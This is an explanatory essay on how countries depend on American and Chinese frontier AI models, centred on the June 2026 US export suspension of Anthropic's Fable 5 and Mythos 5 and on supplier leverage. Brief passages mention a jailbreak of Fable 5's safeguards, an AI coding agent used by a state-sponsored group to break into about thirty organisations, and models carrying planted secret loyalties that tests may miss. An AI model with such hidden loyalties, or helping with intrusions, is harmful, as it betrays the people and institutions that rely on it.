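# Whose AI models to rely on: trust, dependence and the concentration of power

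## What a country trusts when it relies on someone else's AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Most other countries have no comparable model, and their hospitals, banks and government offices use those companies' models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe the United States and China as producer states and all other countries as, to varying degrees, dependent states. Many governments now worry that relying on a foreign model gives somebody abroad power over whether it keeps working, what it costs and what its answers contain.

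Suppose a health ministry in a mid-sized European country sets up a service that answers patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments. The ministry has no model of its own, so it pays to use an American company's model through a cloud provider, which rents out computers in its data centres. The ministry relies on the AI company to keep the service running at a price it can pay, and on the American government to allow the sale. It relies on the cloud provider to keep its machines on and the patients' data private. It also relies on the model to give sound medical answers in the local language, even to questions nobody thought to test. The ministry has contracts with the two companies, but it has no agreement with the American government, and a contract can't ensure that the model's answers are sound.

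### What the maker can still change

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the company sets through training. In the first and longest stage of training, the company has the model predict huge amounts of text. In the later stage, called post-training, the company teaches it how to answer and behave, including which questions to refuse, what tone to take and how to describe a disputed border. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and it happens every time a patient types a question.

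A closed model runs only on computers its maker controls or approves, and others use it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computers, run and change it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, sorted 95 notable models from 2025 by type of access. The most common type, with 45 models, was access through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to the model over the internet.

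The maker of a closed model can retrain, replace, filter, reprice or withdraw it at any time, and the text of every question passes through the maker's machines. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the maker loses most of this control once the weights are downloaded. Whatever the maker put into the model during training remains, but it can't read the questions or take the file back. The maker can still restrict how the model is used through its licence. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military uses. The maker may also decide to keep the next version closed.

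| | Closed model over the internet | Open weights on a rented cloud | Open weights on the ministry's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Can change, reprice or withdraw the model; handles every question | Shaped the model before release; can withhold later versions | Shaped the model before release; can withhold later versions |
| Company's home government | Can order the company to stop serving, or to hand over data | Can restrict later versions; can give orders to the cloud provider if that company is also one of its own | Can restrict later versions |
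| Cloud provider | Can stop the service if the ministry reaches the model through it | Can stop the service; holds the data | Plays no part |
| Ministry | Can leave for another supplier | Can retrain the model or move it elsewhere | Can retrain the model; has to run and secure everything itself |

Some governments have responded to worries of this kind with laws that make companies store data inside the country. These laws help less than they seem to. Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that local storage gives a regulator some oversight but doesn't replace the foreign cloud service, API or model. They add that a model that starts out under national control can become dependent again through its updates and the outside services it connects to. Both work for the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity, and their point about storage is easy to check against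 the ministry's case. The ministry could store its questions on a disk in the capital and still send each one abroad to be answered.

### Trust and reliance

Trust means relying on someone who could choose to let you down, whereas reliance only means acting as if something will work. The philosopher Annette Baier made this distinction in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), using the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of keeping time for them. On Baier's account, to trust someone is to leave something you care about in their power and count on their goodwill towards you, so broken trust feels like betrayal and not just disappointment.

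By that test the ministry relies on the model and trusts the people who made it. If the model recommends a wrong dose because it is bad at pharmacology, it has failed in roughly the way a bridge does, but if somebody at the company trained it to recommend that dose, that person has betrayed the ministry. The patient sees the same answer in both cases, which is partly why the question of origin is hard.

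The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust in terms of interests in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). For Hardin, A trusts B to do a particular thing when A has reason to think that B's own interests include A's, usually because B wants the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. It fits a commercial supplier better than Baier's goodwill does, because an AI company can have reason to serve a ministry well without feeling any goodwill toward it. The company wants the contract renewed and knows that other ministries are watching. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly observe that American AI companies earn a growing amount of revenue abroad, so they would lose money by cutting off foreign customers.

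By the same test, the ministry has much weaker grounds for trusting the company's home government. That government answers to its own voters, has no contract with the ministry, and may consider the ministry's patients much less important than a security problem. It can therefore force a company to break its word even if the company is competent, means well and has every commercial reason to keep it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that existing procedures for judging suppliers had not addressed this risk, because the provider had not failed at anything and could not fix the problem.

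It is hard to say who betrayed the customers in a case like that. The company did not choose to let them down, and the government had never promised them anything. The customers had been relying on a foreign government, probably without thinking about it, much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

Allied governments have an interest in each other's welfare, which gives a ministry some reason to trust a model from a friendly country, but history suggests that allies don't rely fully on that interest. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an ally's assurances of access are never fully credible. Europe also had industrial motives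 for building Galileo, so the project is imperfect evidence of distrust, but its high cost suggests that Europe did not fully believe the American assurances.

### Cutting off and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the general theory in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). They argued that global networks tend to develop hubs, a few points that most of the traffic has to pass through. A state can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using that authority. It can cut an adversary off from the network, which Farrell and Newman called the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect.

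Their main financial example was SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, an example of the panopticon effect. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure, an example of the chokepoint effect.

Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits the same template, except that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. For the health ministry, the chokepoint would be an order to the AI company to stop serving foreign customers, and the panopticon would be access to what patients type. Governments already have considerable legal power over these companies. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid warrant or order demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls,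 wherever the provider stores it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work.

Makers can monitor how customers use their models, and they have done so for defensible reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to break into roughly thirty organisations, and it judged the group to be Chinese state-sponsored. A company probably couldn't catch such a customer without being able to inspect what customers do. Abecassis and colleagues warn that producer states could copy sensitive data and use it for economic or political advantage. The evidence for this kind of government spying is weaker than the evidence for the chokepoint in AI, because the June 2026 withdrawal has already happened.

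The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because the ministry could switch to a rival model that answers well without persuading others to switch too. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own, since it needs the system other banks use. An AI model is therefore a chokepoint only to the extent that good substitutes are scarce, so it matters how many countries produce them.

### How concentrated production is

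Abecassis and colleagues put about 75% of the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train and run models, under American control in 2025, with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The first two figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated shares of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025 by where the machines are located. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.) *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the two countries' combined share at 90%, but it cites the same Epoch data, so it is not a second, independent estimate.

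In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the older estimate. The two estimates use different methods, so the increase may not be real.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but this leaves out smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. An American company's data centre in Ireland is European by location but American by ownership, and the owner probably matters more to a ministry worried about orders from Washington.

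Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty top-ranked models come from the two producer states. They cite CNAS, which wrote the weaker "virtually all" in its August 2026 update. That update uses a ranking from Arena (2026), a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. By 22 November, Arena had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Of the first fifty entries on its 18 November list, 41 were American and 9 Chinese, so "all fifty" still held. The highest entry from any other country, by the French company Mistral, was number 121.

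Mistral's model is closer to the leader than its rank of 121 suggests, because many entries are versions of the same few models. Its score was 100 points below the leader's, which on the kind of scale Arena uses means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time. Mistral's model might be good enough for a service that explains appointment letters.

But models that get similar votes on everyday chat can differ greatly on harder work. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 20th on the same list, within 40 points of the top. When British and American government testers tried it in July 2026 on 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41, Woodward and Rogoyski report, though the testers had switched off those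 models' safeguards. The number of substitutes a country has therefore depends a lot on what it wants to do.

Other countries also build models. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable ones from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, though its list is hand-picked and doesn't cover every model. The countries that build models also depend on others, because a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

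### How origin becomes power

A country could avoid all this by using less foreign AI. Abecassis and colleagues describe that as a choice between dependency and weakness: a country that holds back may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. They are arguing for a joint model-building project among middle-sized countries, and the weakness half of the argument assumes that AI keeps widening the gap between those who have it and those who don't. If it does, most countries will go on relying on models from abroad, and origin can turn into power in several ways:

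- The maker, or its government, can cut off access.
- The supplier can exploit the dependence. Leverage is what it can demand, in money or in policy, because the customer would lose more by being cut off.
- The maker can shape what the model says, deliberately in post-training or without meaning to, through the text it trained on.
- Somebody can plant a secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person, company or state, and tests may miss it.
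- Inside the dependent country, whoever runs the model or holds the contract gains power over everyone who has to use it. A home-made model changes who that is.

Running downloaded weights on domestic computers does much to address the first two but little to address the next two, because the weights still contain whatever the maker trained into the model.

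## How access to a model can be cut off

The clearest case of a government cutting off access to a frontier model is the US Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026. It lasted less than three weeks, but most knowledge of how such a cut-off works in practice comes from it.

### The June 2026 suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with only a limited group of companies and institutions, because it was so good at finding security holes in software that the company thought a wider release too risky. On 9 June it launched two successors. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, for invited organisations that defend software and networks. About 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, already had access to Mythos through this programme, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026),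 in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

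Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, Americans included. The order applied to a Canadian in Chicago as much as to one in Toronto, so blocking whole countries would not have been enough. Companies can do that using internet addresses, which show roughly where users are but not their citizenship. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

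The damage was limited. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few institutions had come to depend on it, as Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council's Africa Center points out. Anthropic's older models kept running, so if the health ministry had moved its patient service to Fable 5 that week, it could have moved back, probably with somewhat worse answers. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses lost the models in the middle of a task, and a customer called Legion LegalTech told a court that the loss was eroding its viability. But what happened in June 2026 is poor evidence of how well customers would cope if a government withdrew a model that hospitals had used for two years, or all of a company's models at once.

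Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to its own foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so for a few days some Americans could use the model again while foreign customers could not. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Published accounts of how long the cutoff lasted differ by a day because some writers count to the end of the controls and others to the day users could log in again.

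*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic had to make in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council adds that Mythos 5 was to stay with approved American organisations. Lutnick also wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back, but they had no part in the agreement and no assurance that it would last.

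### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports say Amazon found it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the letter followed within about a day, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

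David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks described the flaw as serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort. In a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), Sacks also wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 fixed and back on general release as soon as possible.

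Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

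Anthropic's account is easier to check than the government's, because outsiders can test what other public models can find, while the government published no evidence. But Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to call the flaw minor. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes ended the suspension. Some people suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with the company. Rasser thinks a fair observer could conclude that personal animosity played a part, though he puts more weight on the lack of any trusted process for judging the claim. Observers abroad could not tell whether Washington had acted on a serious threat, a mistake or a grudge.

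### Is answering a question an export?

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

Writing a new rule can take months, because the agency usually has to publish a draft and take comments. An "is informed" letter is much quicker. BIS tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was another, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

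The regulations also treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has made a "deemed export" to India. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to citizens or lawful permanent residents, but many AI researchers are neither. A control on the models could therefore deny access to some of the people who would have to repair them.

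The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick cited. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But a power aimed at military-intelligence users in certain countries is an odd basis for a rule that covers all foreigners, and the firm calls this use of it unprecedented.

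The bigger dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user. The user sends a question and gets text back, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user never sees them or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that releasing technology means revealing it and that potential access alone doesn't count, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote use. There would be little need for the bill if the law already covered such use.

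One possible reply from the government is that access to a model's answers amounts to slow access to the technology, because a rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do it. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program's machine-readable form to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable form as a deemed export.

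The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers could be controlled technology, such as instructions that help someone build a cyberattack tool. This seems the better argument, since the answer does reach the user. But it would justify blocking dangerous answers, and would justify banning the entire model only if the company's filters can't reliably block them. Whether they can depends on how serious the flaw is, which the two sides dispute.

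On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued among other things that Congress had never clearly given the executive branch this power. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which makes a ruling on the central question less likely.

Even a good legal case would have been of limited use to a customer. Anthropic objected in public but complied the same evening, and a court would probably have needed days at least. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services, but a lawsuit would keep those services running only if the court suspended the order while it considered the case. Insisting on a data centre inside the country wouldn't help much either. Abdillahi points out that American export jurisdiction generally follows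 the technology and the company, wherever the servers are.

### Approval before release

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order also called for a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, according to Compliance Week. The order explicitly did not require a licence or permit. A writer at Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required one without some basis in statute.

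On 26 June, with Fable 5 still switched off, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. OpenAI accepted the limited release but warned that such an arrangement should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

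Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that these events amount to a licensing system in practice. No law made OpenAI wait, but the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market, and Conner reads that as a threat to any company that declines a "voluntary" request. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But he objects that the administration sets the standards, picks the early users and decides the release date without any statute or published criteria, so it could favour friends and punish critics without anyone knowing.

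Conner works for a liberal think tank, but a writer for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the same diagnosis. When Trump signed the order, the writer predicted that it would turn into involuntary approval, and by 26 June considered the prediction confirmed (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

This still differs from a real licensing system, which would make it illegal to release a model without a licence. OpenAI could lawfully have refused. But the difference probably matters little to a company when Commerce can send it an "is informed" letter on launch day. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The evidence comes from two companies in one summer, though, and a later administration or a court could end the practice.

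The administration declined to publish the framework, which it had reportedly finished by early August. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. Export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could work out whether the rules applied to it even if the government's own tests were secret. No comparable public threshold exists for frontier models.

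Foreign governments know even less than American companies do. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A two-week delay like the one for GPT-5.6 would hardly matter to a health ministry, but it could matter to a national cyber-defence agency if the new model finds flaws that attackers are about to find too.

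### Washington's reasons and the reaction abroad

The American case for such controls starts from the fact that a model that helps defenders find security holes can also help attackers find them. Officials feared that groups in China would use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press. The break-ins that Anthropic detected in September 2025 gave this fear some basis. On the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

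In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) grant that a model with strong hacking abilities and failed safeguards could give a hostile actor real advantages over fragile financial and infrastructure systems. But they think denying access doesn't work. Their main evidence is that Chinese models moved closer to American ones during three years of controls on advanced chips. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, though, which weakens this evidence.

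It matters more whether an attacker who loses access to the American model can get something as good elsewhere. For ordinary tasks, attackers often can. For the hardest hacking work, they apparently could not in July 2026, judging by how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell behind the best closed models in the browser tests. Cutting off access could therefore give defenders some time. It is much harder to see what defenders gained from cutting off hospitals in Canada or Japan. The rule's breadth alarmed allies, and a rule limited to countries of concern would have fitted the stated worry far better.

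French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. G7 leaders met at Evian in France while the models were off, and Anthropic's chief executive also attended. But they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive for foreign customers, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

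African governments had even less say. Abdillahi writes that they read about the order in the news on Monday morning, three days after it took effect. Much of the world depends on American AI, but she argues that African institutions are worse placed than European ones because they have little capital, few domestic research centres and almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on or bargain with. She also sees the order as the latest example of an older dependence, since American, European and Chinese companies already run much of the continent's telecoms, cloud services and digital identity systems. In her view, buying Chinese models instead would only replace one foreign dependency with another.

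### China's version

China's government can also restrict its companies' models. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

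The exemptions matter most to dependent states. The draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign company could keep using a model running in China. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which still gives officials some control. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

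The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of what the United States did in June, when Commerce stopped foreigners from using models on Anthropic's servers. The draft concerns models that leave the country, not remote use. It would make little difference to a ministry that already has a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. But Beijing could delay or refuse the release of later versions, and the ministry's copy would slowly fall behind.

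Before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski had warned that countries using Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington are vulnerable if Beijing changes its mind, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. So far the Chinese controls are only a proposal with generous exemptions, while the American ones have already cut customers off from models. But Beijing could narrow the exemptions later, and foreign users would have no more say in that than they had in June.

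### Limits that companies set

Companies also cut customers off without any order from a government. Anthropic did so in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), which barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a hospital chain in Singapore would lose access if a Chinese group bought most of its shares. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to develop rival ones through distillation. Its reasoning was close to Washington's, but Anthropic could apply it more precisely because a business customer can document who owns it but not the nationality of each user.

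A company can also restrict a model by topic or through its terms of sale. Fable 5 doesn't answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's chatbot passes those to an older model. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Both restrictions have sensible safety reasons, but a health ministry asks many questions about biology, and its privacy rules might forbid a foreign company from keeping patients' data for a month. The ministry could lose much of the model's benefit even if nobody had decided to cut off its access.

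In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause applies to Americans and foreigners alike, but existing customers keep their current access. The same month Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

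If they did so, only a few American companies and those they chose to let in could use the most capable models. A dependent state would then lack access to the frontier even though no government had cut it off. It would also find this harder to protest against than the June order, because the company would have a plausible safety reason and would be treating the American public the same way.

### Encryption and GPS as precedents

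The United States has tried before to keep a powerful kind of software from foreigners. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, as a munition. American companies responded by selling weakened versions abroad or leaving foreign markets. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson, that export controls struggle against software people can copy almost for free. Academics published the methods, programmers wrote open-source versions, and American industry complained about lost sales. Abdillahi gives more credit to European countries acting together, and notes that the EU won freer access for its members first, while African states benefited only incidentally. She fears a similar split for AI, with full models at home and weaker ones abroad. The exemptions of 26 June already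 looked a little like that, since American organisations got Mythos 5 back before anyone else.

The comparison with encryption controls works well for open-weight models and badly for closed ones. A competent programmer in Helsinki could write strong encryption from a published paper on an ordinary computer. Nobody can build a frontier model that way, because it takes vast amounts of computing power and methods that companies keep secret. A foreign bank that had obtained strong encryption software could also keep using it, whatever the US government later decided, while a customer of a closed model has no copy to keep. If the encryption controls failed mainly because people could copy the software, their failure is weak evidence that controls on a closed model would fail too.

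GPS resembles a closed model in that its users depend on a signal that someone else keeps sending. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS because the US government could degrade or deny that signal. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

Galileo helps explain why governments want their own AI models, but it is much weaker evidence that they can have them. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, so Galileo was still worth having when its first services began in 2016, well over a decade after Europe committed to it. A frontier model that took as long would be useless by the time it was finished. A country that did catch up would also have to keep paying, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that keeping up with the best models costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year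 before.

Another difference is that the US government runs GPS and provides the signal for free, while private companies run the AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski think private ownership makes assurances less credible, because a company answers to its shareholders and creditors as well as its government. It could equally make them more credible, since shareholders want the foreign revenue. In June Anthropic pressed hard to get its customers back, and its commercial interest may have helped shorten the suspension, even though it couldn't prevent it.

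The way the US government stopped degrading civilian GPS is less reassuring. The weaker signal had inconvenienced American sailors and hikers as well as foreigners. When President Clinton ended the practice in 2000, he said the military could now deny the signal region by region. In June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so American customers lost Fable 5 too, which probably gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. If AI companies learn to verify their users' nationality reliably, the government could cut off a single country with far less disruption at home, and it might keep the restriction in place for much longer.

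## How much power dependence gives a supplier

A supplier's leverage depends on how much a customer would lose by being cut off, so it is small when the customer can easily go elsewhere. That loss equals the service's value to the customer net of its price, minus the best substitute's value net of its price and the cost of switching.

### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry's patient service runs on an American company's model. The service brings benefits worth €100 million a year, mostly in doctors' time, and the ministry pays the company €20 million, which leaves €80 million. If the company withdrew and no other suitable model existed, the ministry would go back to telephone lines worth €30 million a year after costs. It would then be €50 million a year worse off, so it would do better to accept any demand that costs less than that. The company could raise its price to almost €70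 million. The American government might want something other than money, such as support in a trade dispute.

Suppose a second company offers a slightly worse model at the same price, and this model would be worth €70 million a year to the ministry after payment. Switching to it would cost €25 million in rewritten software, new tests, staff training and weeks of lost service. The ministry would have €45 million left in the first year, so the first company's leverage falls to €35 million. If the ministry spends €3 million a year keeping a tested version of its software ready for the second model, switching costs only €5 million and the leverage falls to €15 million.

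| Best substitute | Value with current supplier (€m) | First-year value of substitute (€m) | Leverage (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone lines | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Second model, no preparation | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Second model, tested in advance | 77 | 62 | 15 |

The ministry would pay the cost of moving only once, and from the second year it would be just €10 million a year worse off with the second model. A supplier therefore has most leverage over customers who can't afford the first year of a move, which probably include health services.

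The nationality of the second company also matters. If it is American too, the ministry can make the two companies compete on price, but the US government could order both to stop, so its leverage stays at €50 million. To reduce that leverage, the ministry needs a fallback that the US government doesn't control.

### Market share and coercive power

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formally models this calculation for whole economies. A powerful country, the "hegemon", controls an input that foreign firms need and makes each firm choose between meeting its demands and losing the input. The firm accepts if complying costs less than losing access. The paper measures the hegemon's power as the logarithm of the firm's profit with access minus the logarithm of its profit without it, which is roughly the percentage of profit the firm would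 lose if cut off. That loss is the upper limit on what the hegemon can demand.

Their main result is that power rises much faster than market share as a hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. If it controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply and withdraws it, the price index of foreign supply rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. For financial services, which are hard to replace, they set σ at 1.78. With 95% of the supply under the hegemon's control, the formula gives a price about 47 times the old one, and with 85% about 11 times. For goods and other services they set σ at 6, and the same two shares give factors of only about 1.8 and 1.5. The loss to the economy is much smaller than these numbers, because firms can also turn to domestic suppliers and finance is a small part of what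 they buy.

The United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that a country buys abroad. Clayton and colleagues find that this coalition would lose an enormous amount of power if its share fell from 90% to 80%. In an article for the IMF, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), they add that an alternative provider with even a 10% share lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion. They think this helps explain why the 2022 sanctions on Russia had a somewhat muted effect. Russia had been developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones since 2014.

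The result assumes that the target economy is too small to affect world prices and that σ stays the same however large the change. It also assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases among existing suppliers but not to build a new industry. The calculation therefore leaves out the disruption of the first weeks, which could be the worst part for an AI service.

In their IMF article, the economists name AI as a field where the same forces apply, but their estimates cover trade in goods and services in 2019, and they give no value of σ for AI models. σ probably varies a lot by task. Chinese models are already a usable alternative for everyday chat, so American leverage there may be modest. In the hardest security work, the best closed models had no real rival last July, and even many weaker suppliers wouldn't have helped.

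The assumption of constant prices is also doubtful for AI. One small country that lost American models could move to a Chinese or French supplier without much effect on the market. If all of Europe had to move in the same month, the remaining suppliers would probably run short of chips and prices would rise, so a 10% alternative would protect each country much less than if it had moved alone.

A supplier can also gain leverage by bundling AI with other goods and services. Clayton and colleagues point out that a threat is stronger when it covers several things at once, as with China's Belt and Road loans, which come bundled with infrastructure and access to manufactured goods. An American programme begun in 2025 promotes AI exports as a full set of chips, software and services. A country that buys the full set risks losing more than the model.

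### What makes switching expensive

Developers often have to change models, which gives some idea of how much work switching takes. Cloud platforms have been retiring the models they host roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), and developers then have to move their products to another model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) counted the changes these moves required in open-source applications. About 78% of the applications only sent the model prompts (written instructions), and for these a typical move changed 2 files and 6 lines of code. Applications that used the model as an agent or gave it tools needed changes to 5 files and 63 lines. Those built on a fine-tuned model, which the developer had trained further on their own examples, needed changes to 14 files and 693 lines, because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model.

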